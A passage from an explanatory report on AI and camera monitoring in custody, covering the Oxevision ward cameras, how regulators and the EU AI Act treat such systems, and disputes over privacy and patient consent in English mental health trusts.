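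The Prison Reform Trust gives this view qualified support. Prisons recorded 327 assaults per 1,000 prisoners in the year to March 2024, and the charity thinks the ministry is right to look for technological help. It adds that if officers get more time with prisoners, prisoners may trust them with better information about what is happening on the wing. But the charity thinks much work remains, and points out that well-established methods already make prisons safer without new algorithms to predict risk.

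### How Oxevision works

The company's early studies, in 2012, involved premature babies and dialysis patients. Psychiatric wards and police custody suites now use the system. A unit about a metre long sits where the bedroom wall meets the ceiling. It contains an infrared-sensitive camera and two infrared lamps that let the camera work in the dark. The lamps may glow faintly red even when the camera is off. The system does not pick up sound, and the company does not install it in bathrooms. Staff see each bedroom as a coloured tile on a fixed monitor in the nurses' office and on two or three portable tablets.

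The software works out whether a room is occupied and where the person is. Each hospital decides which situations the system should flag, and after how long. If a patient lingers by his bedroom door, for example, the tile may turn amber. If he stays there, it turns red and a recorded voice repeats "alert". The Essex trust at the centre of the inquiry also has an alert for anyone who spends more than three minutes in the bathroom, and wards for older people can have one for getting out of bed. A nurse who is busy in room 2 when an alert sounds for room 6 can look at up to 15 seconds of blurred live video before deciding whether to leave. The company blurred the video for privacy, but some customers have said a clear picture would be better.

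Pulse and breathing readings depend on much smaller changes in the image. Each heartbeat flushes the skin, too faintly for the human eye to see, and the software counts these "micro-blushes". For breathing, it counts the rise and fall of the chest. Taking a reading involves three steps:

1. A member of staff selects the room, sees up to 15 seconds of clear live video, and checks that the right person is there and is still.
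2. The software freezes the picture and marks with blue blobs where it intends to measure. The member of staff confirms that the blobs are on the person, because the software can mistake an air mattress for a breathing chest.
3. The screen shows the pulse and breathing rates, and the system stores them with the date and time.

The software can measure a pulse only when some skin is visible. It gives no figure for a pulse outside 50 to 130 beats a minute or for breathing outside 8 to 39 breaths a minute. Cozens accepted that worrying rates generally fall outside those ranges, though she said it depended on the patient.

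A nurse who gets no reading could treat that as a reason to go in, but missing readings are common. In July 2024, staff on one Essex ward opened the function 17,550 times and got a reading 7,884 times, or 45%. Some may have opened it only to see the patient. The Lampard Inquiry's *21 July 2026 Transcript* (2026) reports that managers at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust in the north of England, found their staff using it this way in 2024.

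Between readings, the software keeps estimating pulse and breathing. It plots an average for any five-minute period with at least 75 seconds of high-confidence data. The averages may show a trend, but they are not accurate enough for medical use and do not set off alerts. Elspeth Devanney, a director of nursing at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, confirmed to the Lampard Inquiry that the system does not notify staff when a patient's vital signs change. Oxevision would therefore not have raised the alarm in the invented prison cell described earlier, where software alerted staff to a man's irregular breathing.

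The camera records continuously while the system is on. A hospital can choose to keep clear video for 24 hours. The system then deletes it unless someone has requested a copy following a serious incident. Blurred video, at one frame a second, is usually kept for three months. The system also logs every alert, when staff reset it and on which device, so investigators can establish what the software detected and when.

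### Radar and wearable monitors

Radar sensors and wristbands can also monitor vital signs. A radar sensor sends out weak radio waves and measures how the movement of the chest changes their reflections. It can work through a blanket, and it does not film anyone. A wristband usually shines light into the skin and measures how the reflection varies as blood pulses through. It can keep working when the wearer leaves the room, but it needs charging and people can take it off.

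Proposals for using AI monitoring to protect people in prisons and jails are ahead of the evidence. ICPA's *Deaths in Custody* (2026), a review from an international network on prison oversight, includes an article proposing that biometric monitoring could warn families when a relative in custody is at risk. Families who received a warning would still be unable to open the cell. The network's chair, Michele Deitch, calls the proposal a "provocative vision" and endorses the article's caution that such monitoring must not become intrusive surveillance or let agencies shift their duty of care onto families.

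### The gap between checks

Suppose that an emergency begins at a random moment and that staff must find the person within five minutes. If they look in every 15 minutes, they will be in time only if the emergency begins during the last five minutes before a check, which happens one time in three. With hourly checks, it happens one time in twelve. In general:

chance of being in time = minutes available ÷ minutes between checks

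This applies if the time available is no longer than the gap between checks. Dewa, Broyd and colleagues (2023) also note in *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* that staff in high-secure psychiatric hospitals mostly check on patients by looking through bedroom door windows every 15 to 30 minutes, so they can miss incidents and declining health.

The real chances may be lower. The calculation assumes that staff recognise an emergency when they see one, but a dangerously ill person can look asleep, and Devanney said that staff looking in from the door may not be able to see a patient breathing. Some emergencies, such as fights, are also more likely to start just after an officer has walked past than just before.

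More frequent checks would close the gap, but they take a lot of staff. To check everyone every five minutes on a ward of 20 bedrooms, nurses would have to make 240 checks an hour. At 30 seconds each, this would fully occupy two nurses all night. Some prisons have far too few staff to do this. ICPA reports that four men died in a fight at Washington State Prison in Georgia in January 2026, when the prison had 28% of its authorised staff.

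The best argument for AI monitoring as a safety net is that a monitor does not have to be very good to improve on hourly checks. If the checks continue and a monitor that works independently of them brings help in time in 60% of emergencies, the chance of reaching someone in time rises from 8% to 63%.

The result changes if the custodian makes fewer checks. A prison that installs the monitor and checks hourly instead of every 15 minutes makes its prisoners less safe unless the monitor brings timely help in more than three out of eleven emergencies, or 27%. Meeting that threshold depends on how quickly staff respond as well as on what the monitor detects. If it detects half of all emergencies and staff arrive in time for half of those, prisoners get timely help in only 25% of emergencies, which is too few.

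The figure also varies with the emergency. Oxevision probably contributes close to nothing when a patient quietly stops breathing in bed, because she has not moved anywhere that would set off an alert. It could contribute much more when a frail man climbs out of bed at night while a nurse is nearby. Devanney thought her trust had seen this benefit on its wards for older people, which have alerts for leaving the bed.

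Monitoring also does little for someone in custody when staff already know about the emergency. In December 2023, Jason Phillips struggled to breathe in a New York prison because of an easily treatable throat infection. According to ICPA, he and his cellmate begged for help for hours, and nurses checked him twice but concluded that he was "playing games". He died. Supporters of monitoring could argue that a recorded breathing rate might have been harder for the nurses to dismiss than a prisoner's word, but staff didn't need a sensor to learn that he was in trouble.

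### Sleep and danger to staff

In-person checks can also do harm. A nurse who cannot see whether a patient is breathing may have to switch on a light or go into the room, and for some patients this happens four times an hour. Oxford Health hoped that cameras would help its patients sleep, and Cozens argued that patients who sleep well are better able to take part in therapy the next morning.

Patients at Broadmoor, a high-secure hospital in southern England, made the same complaint. Dewa and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff there between December 2022 and March 2023. Patients described noise at night and lights shone through their windows, and most preferred the cameras to physical checks. The patient sample was small, came from one hospital, and excluded those whom staff could not safely let the researchers interview. Patients can still reliably report whether a torch woke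 them. Several also recalled a man who had died in a room with the system installed, but patients' accounts cannot settle whether the cameras prevent deaths.

The argument that cameras help patients sleep conflicts with the argument that they are only a backup to staff checks. If staff carry out every check as before, they wake just as many people, so the cameras help patients sleep only if they replace some part of a check. Many of the Broadmoor patients could not understand why the physical checks continued.

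Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys has found a narrow way to do this. Staff still go to each bedroom every hour. If the patient is settled, has agreed to the arrangement and is not on closer observation because of risk, they take a reading from outside the door instead of going in. Devanney agreed that this saves no staff time. In its 2019 business case, the trust had forecast savings of more than £1 million a year from cutting closer observations by a fifth, but she said those savings never came, which fits her claim that the cameras did not replace staff.

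The argument is different in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate patients who may be violent. A patient there may recently have had a fast-acting sedative, so staff have good reason to monitor his breathing while it is dangerous to approach him. Devanney said her staff always try to take measurements by hand first. If they can't, the camera supplies two of the six measurements they use to detect physical deterioration, but not blood pressure.

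Taking two measurements is better than taking none, which may be the realistic alternative. For three years, South London's trust used the system to monitor the health of one woman being cared for in isolation, with less risk to staff. The trust identified no problems. Some female staff at Broadmoor also felt safer when they did not have to enter the rooms of aggressive patients. In 2025, North East London's reviewers recommended phasing the cameras out of both seclusion rooms and bedrooms, but a second paper in January 2026 recommended keeping them in seclusion rooms with stronger oversight.

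### When doing without a monitor could breach the duty

A patient in custody cannot switch off a camera she dislikes or buy one she wants, so she has only the protection that the custodian chooses to give her. If a custodian knows that people die between checks and already owns a device that would save some of them, leaving it unused looks morally much like cancelling a check.

A court can find someone negligent for not using a useful device, even if few others use it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court did not accept the excuse that most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. A family could make a similar argument against a jail that had not used a reliable monitor. But the family would have to show that the monitor would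 probably have brought help in time, whereas nobody doubted that a radio could receive a forecast.

The software must therefore detect the kind of emergency that threatened this person, staff must be near enough to respond, and the custodian must not have funded the device by cutting checks that worked better. The device must also compare well with other uses of the money. If hiring another night officer would save more lives than buying cameras, buying the cameras would be a mistake.

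The duty also has to vary between patients. Staff at Broadmoor pointed out that some patients' illnesses already involve a fear of being watched. A camera may add to the distress that brought such a patient into hospital, so good care could mean leaving it off. Cozens accepted that the system may not suit everybody.

Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys is reviewing its use of Oxevision and may stop using it. Devanney warned that removing the system suddenly could create risk, because patients and staff have come to understand what it does for them. A nurse who has had bed alerts for five years may no longer listen for footsteps at night. The trust would therefore need to withdraw the system gradually and add checks while staff adjusted, even if it decided that buying the cameras had been a mistake.

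## The view that AI is acceptable in custody only under strict conditions

NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* tell hospitals to plan how they would withdraw a technology before they start using it. NHS England, which leads the health service in England, does not oppose ward monitoring. Like most regulators and standard-setters who have written about AI in custody, it would let software assist staff, but only under conditions that would seem excessive in a shop or office.

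The case for stricter conditions rests on the custodian's power. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024) describes criminal penalties as among the strongest powers that a state exercises over individuals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) refer to a "power imbalance" between law enforcement bodies and the people they deal with. A person in custody may never learn that software made a mistake about him, and if he does, he has to complain to the institution that holds him.

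### The four main texts and their legal force

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including the UK, and is separate from the European Union. Its recommendation covers prisons and probation services and asks governments to "be guided" by its rules. A prisoner cannot sue for a breach of the recommendation, but the European Court of Human Rights has often cited the Council's earlier prison rules when deciding what the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Wahl (2024), in *Council of Europe Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in Prisons and Probation*, describes the recommendation as complementing the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it.

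The EU's AI Act is binding law in all 27 member states. It does not govern prisons or hospitals in Great Britain or the United States, where most of the systems described so far are used. Its heaviest duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

NHS England's eight principles, published in February 2025, cover all NHS-funded mental health wards in England. They are guidance, and only the laws behind them, such as the Human Rights Act 1998, bind hospitals. The CQC's guide for inspectors is also guidance, but it lists regulations on matters such as consent, dignity and staffing that the CQC can enforce, and a ward could breach these by using the technology badly.

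None of the four texts is specific to care homes. The CQC has more general guidance on surveillance in care services, and the AI Act applies to European care homes only if they use a type of product it covers. The AI Act is the only one of the four that deals with immigration detention.

### The conditions they share

Under the Council of Europe's recommendation, prisons should use AI only if it is strictly necessary, and in the way that least affects human rights. A prison with fights in its exercise yard, for example, would have to ask whether an extra officer would solve the problem and, if not, whether cameras in the yard would be enough without cameras in the cells. The *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024), a draft commentary from before the ministers adopted the text, would have kept AI surveillance out of ordinary cells except when there was an acute danger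 of self-harm or violence. The adopted rules do not include this limit.

A necessary system can still be out of proportion to the risk. An alert that tells staff when a patient gets out of bed may be reasonable for a frail man who has fallen twice this month, but not for a younger patient on the same ward who has never fallen and is frightened of the camera. NHS England therefore wants staff to decide patient by patient, and says that hospitals must never apply a technology as a "blanket approach" to a whole ward. The care plan should record why staff are using the technology, when they will review its use and how the patient can withdraw consent, and the patient should get a copy. Cameras that are on by default for everyone who enters a room, as in North East London's seclusion rooms, are hard to reconcile with deciding patient by patient.

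The standard-setters differ on how much consent can achieve. NHS England wants staff to seek it from every patient who has the capacity to give it. If a patient lacks capacity, someone with legal authority may consent for her, or staff may decide in her best interests after involving her family or an advocate. The CQC asks for less when patients are detained under the Mental Health Act, saying that hospitals should consider their views. The Council of Europe's draft commentary did not in principle accept a prisoner's consent as a proper legal basis for processing his data, because of the imbalance of power. This objection has merit, since a prisoner who fears that a refusal will count against him at his next review may agree to anything. The other conditions matter more if consent protects people in custody so poorly.

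One condition is that the system has a stated purpose. NHS England tells hospitals to define what a tool is for when they buy it, and to repeat their assessments before they use it in a different type of ward. The Council of Europe says that prisons should use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. A prison that installs a sensor to detect medical emergencies should not later search its records for evidence that a prisoner was out of bed after lights-out. The CQC applies the same idea to ward cameras, which it regards as a therapeutic tool. Hospitals should not use them as CCTV to detect abuse or crime except in exceptional circumstances, such as corroborating an allegation that a member of staff abused a patient. They may not use the cameras covertly, and should put up signs saying where the cameras are and whom to contact about them.

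The texts also leave decisions to people. The Council of Europe recommends that designated professionals, not software, should take any decision that follows from a risk assessment. Louisiana's rule, which lets a program's rating block parole automatically, would conflict with this if a European state adopted it. Under the same recommendation, AI should assist prison staff without replacing them, and remote diagnosis should not replace face-to-face care. NHS England likewise rejects technology as a "solution" to low staffing. It allows tools that free nurses from other tasks, provided that hospitals check whether the tools really save time and whether nurses spend that time with patients.

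Somebody outside the institution should also check whether the system works. The Council of Europe calls for independent evaluation at regular intervals and says the initial budget should cover it. NHS England asks hospitals to assess the evidence before they buy a system, and to run an independently evaluated trial if the evidence is limited. The CQC dates the widespread use of ward cameras to at least 2018, seven years before NHS England published this advice. NHS England also quotes a review it requested, which found that the evidence did not support surveillance technologies as a way to improve safety on mental health wards. By NHS England's standard, many hospitals should have run an independently evaluated trial before fitting cameras across their wards.

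Finally, a person needs a way to challenge the result. The Council of Europe recommends human review and an effective complaint procedure whenever a decision based on AI affects someone's rights. The AI Act lets people complain to the supervising authority and, for many decisions based on high-risk systems, ask the custodian to explain the system's role. But prisoners have no reason to ask unless they know that a program scored them.

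### How the AI Act decides what is high-risk

A system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. The more important one for custody is through Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas, including law enforcement, migration and essential services. The other is through product safety law. According to the European Commission, an AI system qualifies this way if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product must be assessed by an independent body.

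Suppliers can exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A program that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every box of a risk form would qualify. Suppliers can never exempt a program that profiles people by using their personal data to evaluate or predict their behaviour. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to avoid the high-risk label, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as set by the supplier.

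Being high-risk does not make a system illegal. It gives the supplier and the custodian duties, three groups of which matter most here.

Article 14 sets design requirements, mainly for the supplier, who must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

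Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. A custodian must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system endangers people, it must suspend use and report the problem. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so they may be gone if a bereaved family's lawyer asks for them a year after a death. It must also tell people when a system on the Annex III list helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, however, a separate directive governs this last duty and lets states delay or restrict the information, so prisoners may learn less than other people.

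Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a listed system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how and how often the custodian will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it, and what the custodian will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The custodian then notifies the supervising authority of the results. Article 27 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

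### Four systems tested against the Act

Suppose custodians in an EU country used four systems like those described so far. The table gives each system's likely status under the Act and the Commission's draft guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

| System | Likely status | Reason | What might take it outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention risk score | High-risk | On the list, under migration | Officials wrote all the rules by hand, so it may not count as AI |
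| Prison violence predictor | High-risk | On the list, under law enforcement | It predicts only breaches of prison rules that are not crimes |
| Ward camera | High-risk if it measures pulse or breathing | Medical device law | It tracks only movement |
| Care-home fall detector | Usually not high-risk | Rarely needs an independent assessment | Already outside in most cases |

The detention score is the clearest case. The European Commission counts a system as high-risk if it produces an individual score, category or flag that can influence decisions on detention, even if an officer has the final say. Because the program profiles people, the supplier cannot claim an exemption. But the AI Act covers only AI, and in one of its examples the Commission treats a program that follows fixed rules as not being AI. A detention score could therefore fall outside the Act if officials decided by hand how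 many points each fact about a detainee is worth. The program that calculates release dates in England and Wales would probably fall outside it for the same reason if an EU country used it.

The violence predictor is on the high-risk list because the Commission treats prison services as law enforcement authorities when they carry out criminal penalties. The Commission's examples include a prison that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record, violence inside the prison or socio-economic data. A tool that predicts which prisoners will be attacked would also be high-risk, under a separate entry for potential victims of crime. A tool that predicts all misconduct is less clearly covered, since refusing to return to a cell may break prison rules without being a crime.

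The Act bans crime predictions based solely on profiling or on someone's personality traits. The Commission thinks that prison tools generally avoid the ban because a conviction, or detention on suspicion of an offence, links the person to a crime through verifiable facts. This reasoning is not fully convincing, because a fraud conviction is a verifiable fact but weak evidence that a prisoner will hit someone.

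The ward camera can count as high-risk only through medical device law, because a hospital ward is not a law enforcement body and the list of high-risk uses does not include watching patients. EU law generally requires an independent assessment of software that monitors vital signs, so a camera that measures pulse and breathing would probably be high-risk. A camera that only detects when a patient leaves her bed might not be. The list does include AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for emergency care, but software that alerts the nurses on duty probably does neither.

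The fall detector is the least likely to count as high-risk. Many such sensors are not medical devices, and some of those that are belong to the lowest risk class, for which suppliers mostly certify their own products. A detector that called an ambulance by itself might be high-risk as a system that dispatches emergency services, but one that alerts a carer on site probably is not.

How a supplier describes its product can also affect whether the high-risk duties apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. It treats AI as having a safety function if the supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience. A supplier that calls its sensor a convenience for staff therefore has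 a better chance of avoiding the high-risk duties than one that advertises an identical sensor as a way to prevent deaths.

The oddest result is that the Commission generally does not treat prison camera software as high-risk if it detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone. That would change if the software also claimed to recognise anger. A prison could therefore watch a man in his cell all night for signs of violence with fewer duties under the Act than if it calculated his risk score once a year. The Commission explains that its list of high-risk uses mainly covers systems that authorities apply directly to people or that can materially influence decisions. But if a man collapses during a fight and the software raises no alert, help may not come. The list is better suited to recorded custody decisions than to continuous monitoring, on which a prisoner's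 life may depend.

### When the Act's duties begin

As of December 2026, no custodian in the EU has to comply with Articles 14, 26 or 27. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. These systems include those used in law enforcement, for which the duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for medical devices and other regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

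Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But the original Act gave older systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, so a prison service that buys a violence predictor in November 2027 could have more than two years before the new duties apply. The ban on some kinds of crime prediction already applies.

The July amendments also weakened a training duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A prison could plausibly claim to meet the new duty by sending its night staff a leaflet about the new cameras.

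### Which regulator is responsible

In England, several bodies share responsibility for a single ward camera. NHS England writes the principles, and the CQC inspects the care that patients receive. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, not the CQC, regulates medical devices. The CQC refers hospitals to the Information Commissioner's Office for the rules on recordings.

Suppose the camera gives a wrong pulse reading, a nurse relies on it and skips a check, and the hospital keeps the video too long. The device regulator would deal with the reading, the CQC with the skipped check and the Information Commissioner with the video. Each could investigate its own part properly without anyone deciding whether the camera should have been in the room.

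In *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), Stop Oxevision, a campaign led by people with experience of psychiatric care, accuses regulators and national bodies of passing responsibility to one another, avoiding a clear position or staying silent. It points out that a decade has passed since the technology first reached mental health wards, and more than five years since NHS England first heard of concerns about it.

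The EU's AI Act requires data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, to supervise AI used in law enforcement and migration. This gives prisoners and detainees a more obvious place to complain. But suppliers register these systems in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see, so a prisoner's lawyer cannot use it to find out which systems the prison uses.

### The objection that the guidance is vague and unenforced

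NSUN called NHS England's principles "vague and disappointing" when they appeared. Its main complaint is that hospitals face no consequences for ignoring them. NHS England warns hospitals that unlawful use could lead to legal challenges from patients, and NSUN replies that patients should not be responsible for making sure their own care is legal. This is reasonable, since someone on a locked ward is not well placed to start a human rights claim.

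NSUN also objects that the principles never name Oxevision, although concern about that product prompted them. It further objects that they recommend designing services with patients but do not show that NHS England did so itself. The principles refer to two engagement projects, a national conference and a study of ward cameras, but do not mention patients when describing them. NSUN wants an end to ward cameras and enforceable safeguards that patients help to write.

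The regulators' guidance contains part of their answer. NHS England says that hospitals and their staff already have a legal duty to respect patients' human rights. The CQC tells inspectors to apply its guide through its normal assessment and enforcement processes. The regulators could add that deciding patient by patient requires some vagueness, because a rule exact enough to settle in advance who should have a camera would be a blanket rule, which NHS England is trying to prevent.

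That answer works for proportionality, which takes judgement, but many of the other conditions are easy to check. An inspector could ask for the care plans of ten patients and see whether each includes a reason for the camera and a review date. If the reason is worded identically in all ten, the hospital is probably using a blanket approach. NHS England could require hospitals to publish the results of such checks without telling nurses which patients to monitor.

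Besides publishing principles, NHS England wrote to hospital trusts about the technology in 2023, later followed up with them and referred ten to the CQC, according to Stop Oxevision's account of evidence that the Lampard Inquiry heard in October 2026. The campaign says that its own unpaid work, including a review of trusts, prompted much of this. If so, the regulators can act, but they have depended on former patients to identify where the problems are.

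Lawyers for Stop Oxevision, for bereaved families and for the charity INQUEST now support calls for Baroness Lampard, who chairs the inquiry, to recommend removing Oxevision in Essex and nationally without waiting for her final report. Such a recommendation would carry great public weight but, like NHS England's principles, would not be legally binding.

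## The view that some watching and deciding must stay with people

Better enforcement of NHS England's principles would not satisfy everyone. Rachel Harger, a solicitor at Bindmans who represents Stop Oxevision, told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all". In her view, asking patients' permission does not justify filming them in their bedrooms day and night if the hospital has no clear, evidence-based reason to do so. People who agree with her want custodians to stop some uses of AI rather than manage them better.

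Counsel to the Lampard Inquiry (2025) described Stop Oxevision as a national volunteer network of current and former NHS inpatients. NSUN supports its campaign, as do some bereaved families and their lawyers. They tend to make several arguments at once, but each is a case for stopping different things. For example, someone who thinks only an official should decide whether to detain a person might not object to a fall sensor.

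### Filming as a harm in itself

Even a camera that never missed an emergency would film patients while they undressed, cried and slept. On a locked ward, the bathroom may be the only place a patient can get away from it, and in Essex the system also times how long patients spend there. In Woodward's *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*, a former patient known as Miss B said that staff came in when she showered and asked her to hurry up because they were getting "loads of alerts".

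The filming is also disproportionate to the emergencies it might catch. On the hypothetical ward of 20 bedrooms with one emergency a month, round-the-clock cameras would record up to 14,400 hours of footage for each emergency, nearly all of it showing people in no danger. Hits Radio reported that Cozens, the supplier's head of patient safety, answered "Possibly, yes" when counsel to the inquiry asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy.

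The supplier has cited the 15-second limit on live video as a privacy protection. But the patient cannot tell when anyone is looking, and Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* points out that staff can press the button again as often as they like and that nothing stops them from recording the screen on their own devices.

For some patients, this uncertainty worsens the illness that put them in hospital. If a woman believes that strangers are spying on her, a nurse would normally reassure her that nobody is, but the nurse cannot honestly say that when there is a camera on the wall. Tammy Smith, whose daughter Sophie Alderman died in an Essex hospital in 2022, told the inquiry that the monitoring had contributed to her daughter's paranoia.

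The company replied to Williamson that "unmonitored bedrooms introduce immediate, severe risks", and said that its system had flagged hundreds of incidents of self-harm on Essex wards. Supporters can also point out that staff checks are intrusive. Most of the Broadmoor patients Dewa and colleagues interviewed preferred the cameras to a nurse with a torch. The harm varies between patients, so it is a much stronger argument against filming people who object than against filming those who prefer the camera.

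NSUN doubts that the second group is as large as it looks. It argues that the reassured patients the supplier cites have often overestimated or misunderstood what the technology can do. A patient may sleep well because she thinks the camera will call a nurse if her breathing becomes dangerous, which Oxevision does not do. NSUN also cites a 2023 report in which the Chief Inspector of Prisons called the technology "intrusive and unnecessary" as a routine practice, a judgement that leaves room for exceptional cases.

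Radar would answer much of this objection because it takes no pictures. But a patient who fears surveillance may find an invisible sensor that follows her around the room just as frightening as a camera.

### Whether safety depends on relationships

A nurse who looks in on a patient can talk to him as well as check that he is safe, whereas a camera lets staff check only his safety. *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) reports that Smith told the inquiry the technology "actually takes away human interaction" and that patients need someone to ask whether they are OK.

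Her point is about safety as well as kindness. Trouble on a ward often starts before anything happens that a camera could detect. A man hears that his weekend leave is off, or a woman has a bad phone call with her sister. A nurse who knows them may notice that something is wrong and sit with them for ten minutes, which may prevent an emergency. The software can at best report an emergency once it has begun. Miss B described the result as "never being alone, but also no-one's there".

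According to the Lampard Inquiry, reviewers at North East London's trust found legitimate concerns that Oxevision harmed therapeutic and personalised care. The trust had given the review to its Relational Care Faculty, which was likely to be alert to this problem. But East London's trust, which has kept its cameras, also lists an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation" among the risks.

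The supplier does not dispute that relationships matter. Cozens told the inquiry that the system frees staff from paperwork, and a nurse with less paperwork has more time to talk. So the two sides disagree about whether nurses on wards with cameras spend more or less time with their patients. A trust could find out by recording that time before and after installing the cameras.

The argument from relationships is weaker at night and in physical emergencies. Knowing a patient well does not help a nurse notice that he has just had a seizure behind a closed door. Many wards and prisons also rely on temporary staff who met the people in their care only a few hours ago. Contact can also be bad. The nurses who decided that Jason Phillips was "playing games" examined him in person twice.

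Campaigners would answer that these are reasons to hire and train better staff. NSUN treats Oxevision as an example of a wider failure to face the real causes of, and solutions to, the mental health crisis. A ward manager could agree and still want something to cover tonight's shift, because new nurses take years to train. But a stopgap that seems to work could make hiring look less urgent.

### Whether a detained patient can consent

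To give valid consent, a patient must have the mental capacity to decide, know what she is agreeing to, and be free to say no. Detention makes that freedom doubtful, because the clinicians who ask for permission to switch on the camera also decide when she can go outside, whether she can visit her children and when she can go home. If she suspects that cooperative patients get out sooner, she may not feel free to refuse, even if no one has threatened her.

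If a patient fears cameras, staff may see her objection as a symptom, and the symptom as evidence that she lacks capacity. They could then overrule her because of the same fear that makes the camera harmful to her. To prevent this, English law provides that an unwise decision does not prove a lack of capacity. But staff still have to tell a delusion about bedroom cameras from a sensible dislike of them, which would lead many people with no mental illness to refuse too.

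Even a patient whose refusal is accepted may not be sure that the camera is off. The unit stays on the wall, and its lamps may glow faintly even when the camera isn't running, so she has to take the staff's word.

### Miss B's complaint

Miss B entered a ward run by the Essex trust in October 2021. At first a member of staff always stayed with her. Later she could be alone in her room, and she became afraid of the system there. She told Woodward that nobody asked for her consent, that the ward displayed no information about the cameras, and that staff contradicted one another about whether the system was recording her and how long the trust kept the video. She asked staff to turn the system off, and they refused. She stayed on the ward for another five or six months.

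In spring 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the NHS in England, partly upheld her complaint. Williamson lists four failings by the trust:

1. It did not seek her consent.
2. It did not give her adequate information about the technology.
3. It did not turn the camera off when she asked.
4. It did not keep good enough records to explain how the system had formed part of her care.

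The ombudsman found that the trust's use of Oxevision had made Miss B more anxious and less trusting, and told the trust to pay her £925. Ann Sheridan, the trust's executive nurse, apologised and said the trust was changing how it sought consent.

Although the sum was small, the ruling changed how the trust used the system. According to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), the trust carried out a "rapid review" and considered whether to pause the system or keep it with immediate controls. It kept the system but switched the cameras off by default, and staff may turn one on only if the patient gives informed consent. The trust also commissioned a wider review of the technology.

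Harger sees the case as a sign of "broader legal exposure" for other trusts that work in similar ways. That seems right, but the ombudsman did not condemn the cameras themselves. Its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, took the conditional view that technology could greatly improve health outcomes if hospitals followed national guidelines. Miss B's answer came more than four years after she entered the ward, too late to help her as a patient there. Campaigners could argue from this delay that safeguards that work only through complaints protect later patients at best.

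### How four trusts handle consent

The Lampard Inquiry asked other trusts how they used Oxevision, to compare them with Essex. The trusts' rules differ most on what happens when a patient refuses its use.

| Trust | Where it uses the cameras | Consent rule | If a patient refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and rooms for people detained in a crisis, after ending use on most wards | None in these rooms; opt-in for bedrooms by October 2023 | The camera stays on in these rooms |
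| East London | Seclusion areas only, on 13 wards | No standard process for asking | Clinicians discuss the objection and decide |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 wards | Opt-in since installation | The camera stays off unless she lacks capacity and staff judge it to be in her best interests; seclusion has its own exceptions |
| Essex | Patients' bedrooms | Opt-in since the Miss B ruling | The camera stays off |

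North East London's history is the best test of whether an opt-in rule solves the problem. Under the trust's first procedure, in 2021, staff had to tell patients about the cameras but did not need their consent. Patients could ask for their cameras to be switched off, and staff would do so "if clinically safe". By October 2023 the trust was on version 38 of the procedure, and the cameras were off by default except in the seclusion and crisis rooms.

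The inquiry's summary calls this opt-in consent, but it quotes a garbled sentence saying that staff should turn a camera on only "in response to identified and or with consent". A word such as "risk" seems to be missing after "identified". If so, a nurse could reasonably have read the rule as letting her turn the camera on for an identified risk, even without the patient's consent.

In 2025 the trust asked for the review while considering whether to renew its contract for four years. The reviewers reported in July that they had found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. Poor records would produce the same finding, so it does not prove that staff coerced anyone. But a trust that films people in their bedrooms should be able to show that those people agreed, and this trust could not show it after almost two years of an opt-in rule. The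 reviewers also found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, as well as significant safety concerns. They advised the trust to stop using it in any bedroom.

Essex had similar problems before its rule changed. Novara Media reports that the trust admitted its staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent" and that it "should have done better". A patient can imply consent to a blood test by rolling up her sleeve, but it makes little sense to infer her consent to a camera that was already in the room when she arrived. An internal review in 2025 then gave the trust only "limited assurance" about consent, so its managers had a warning before the ombudsman ruled.

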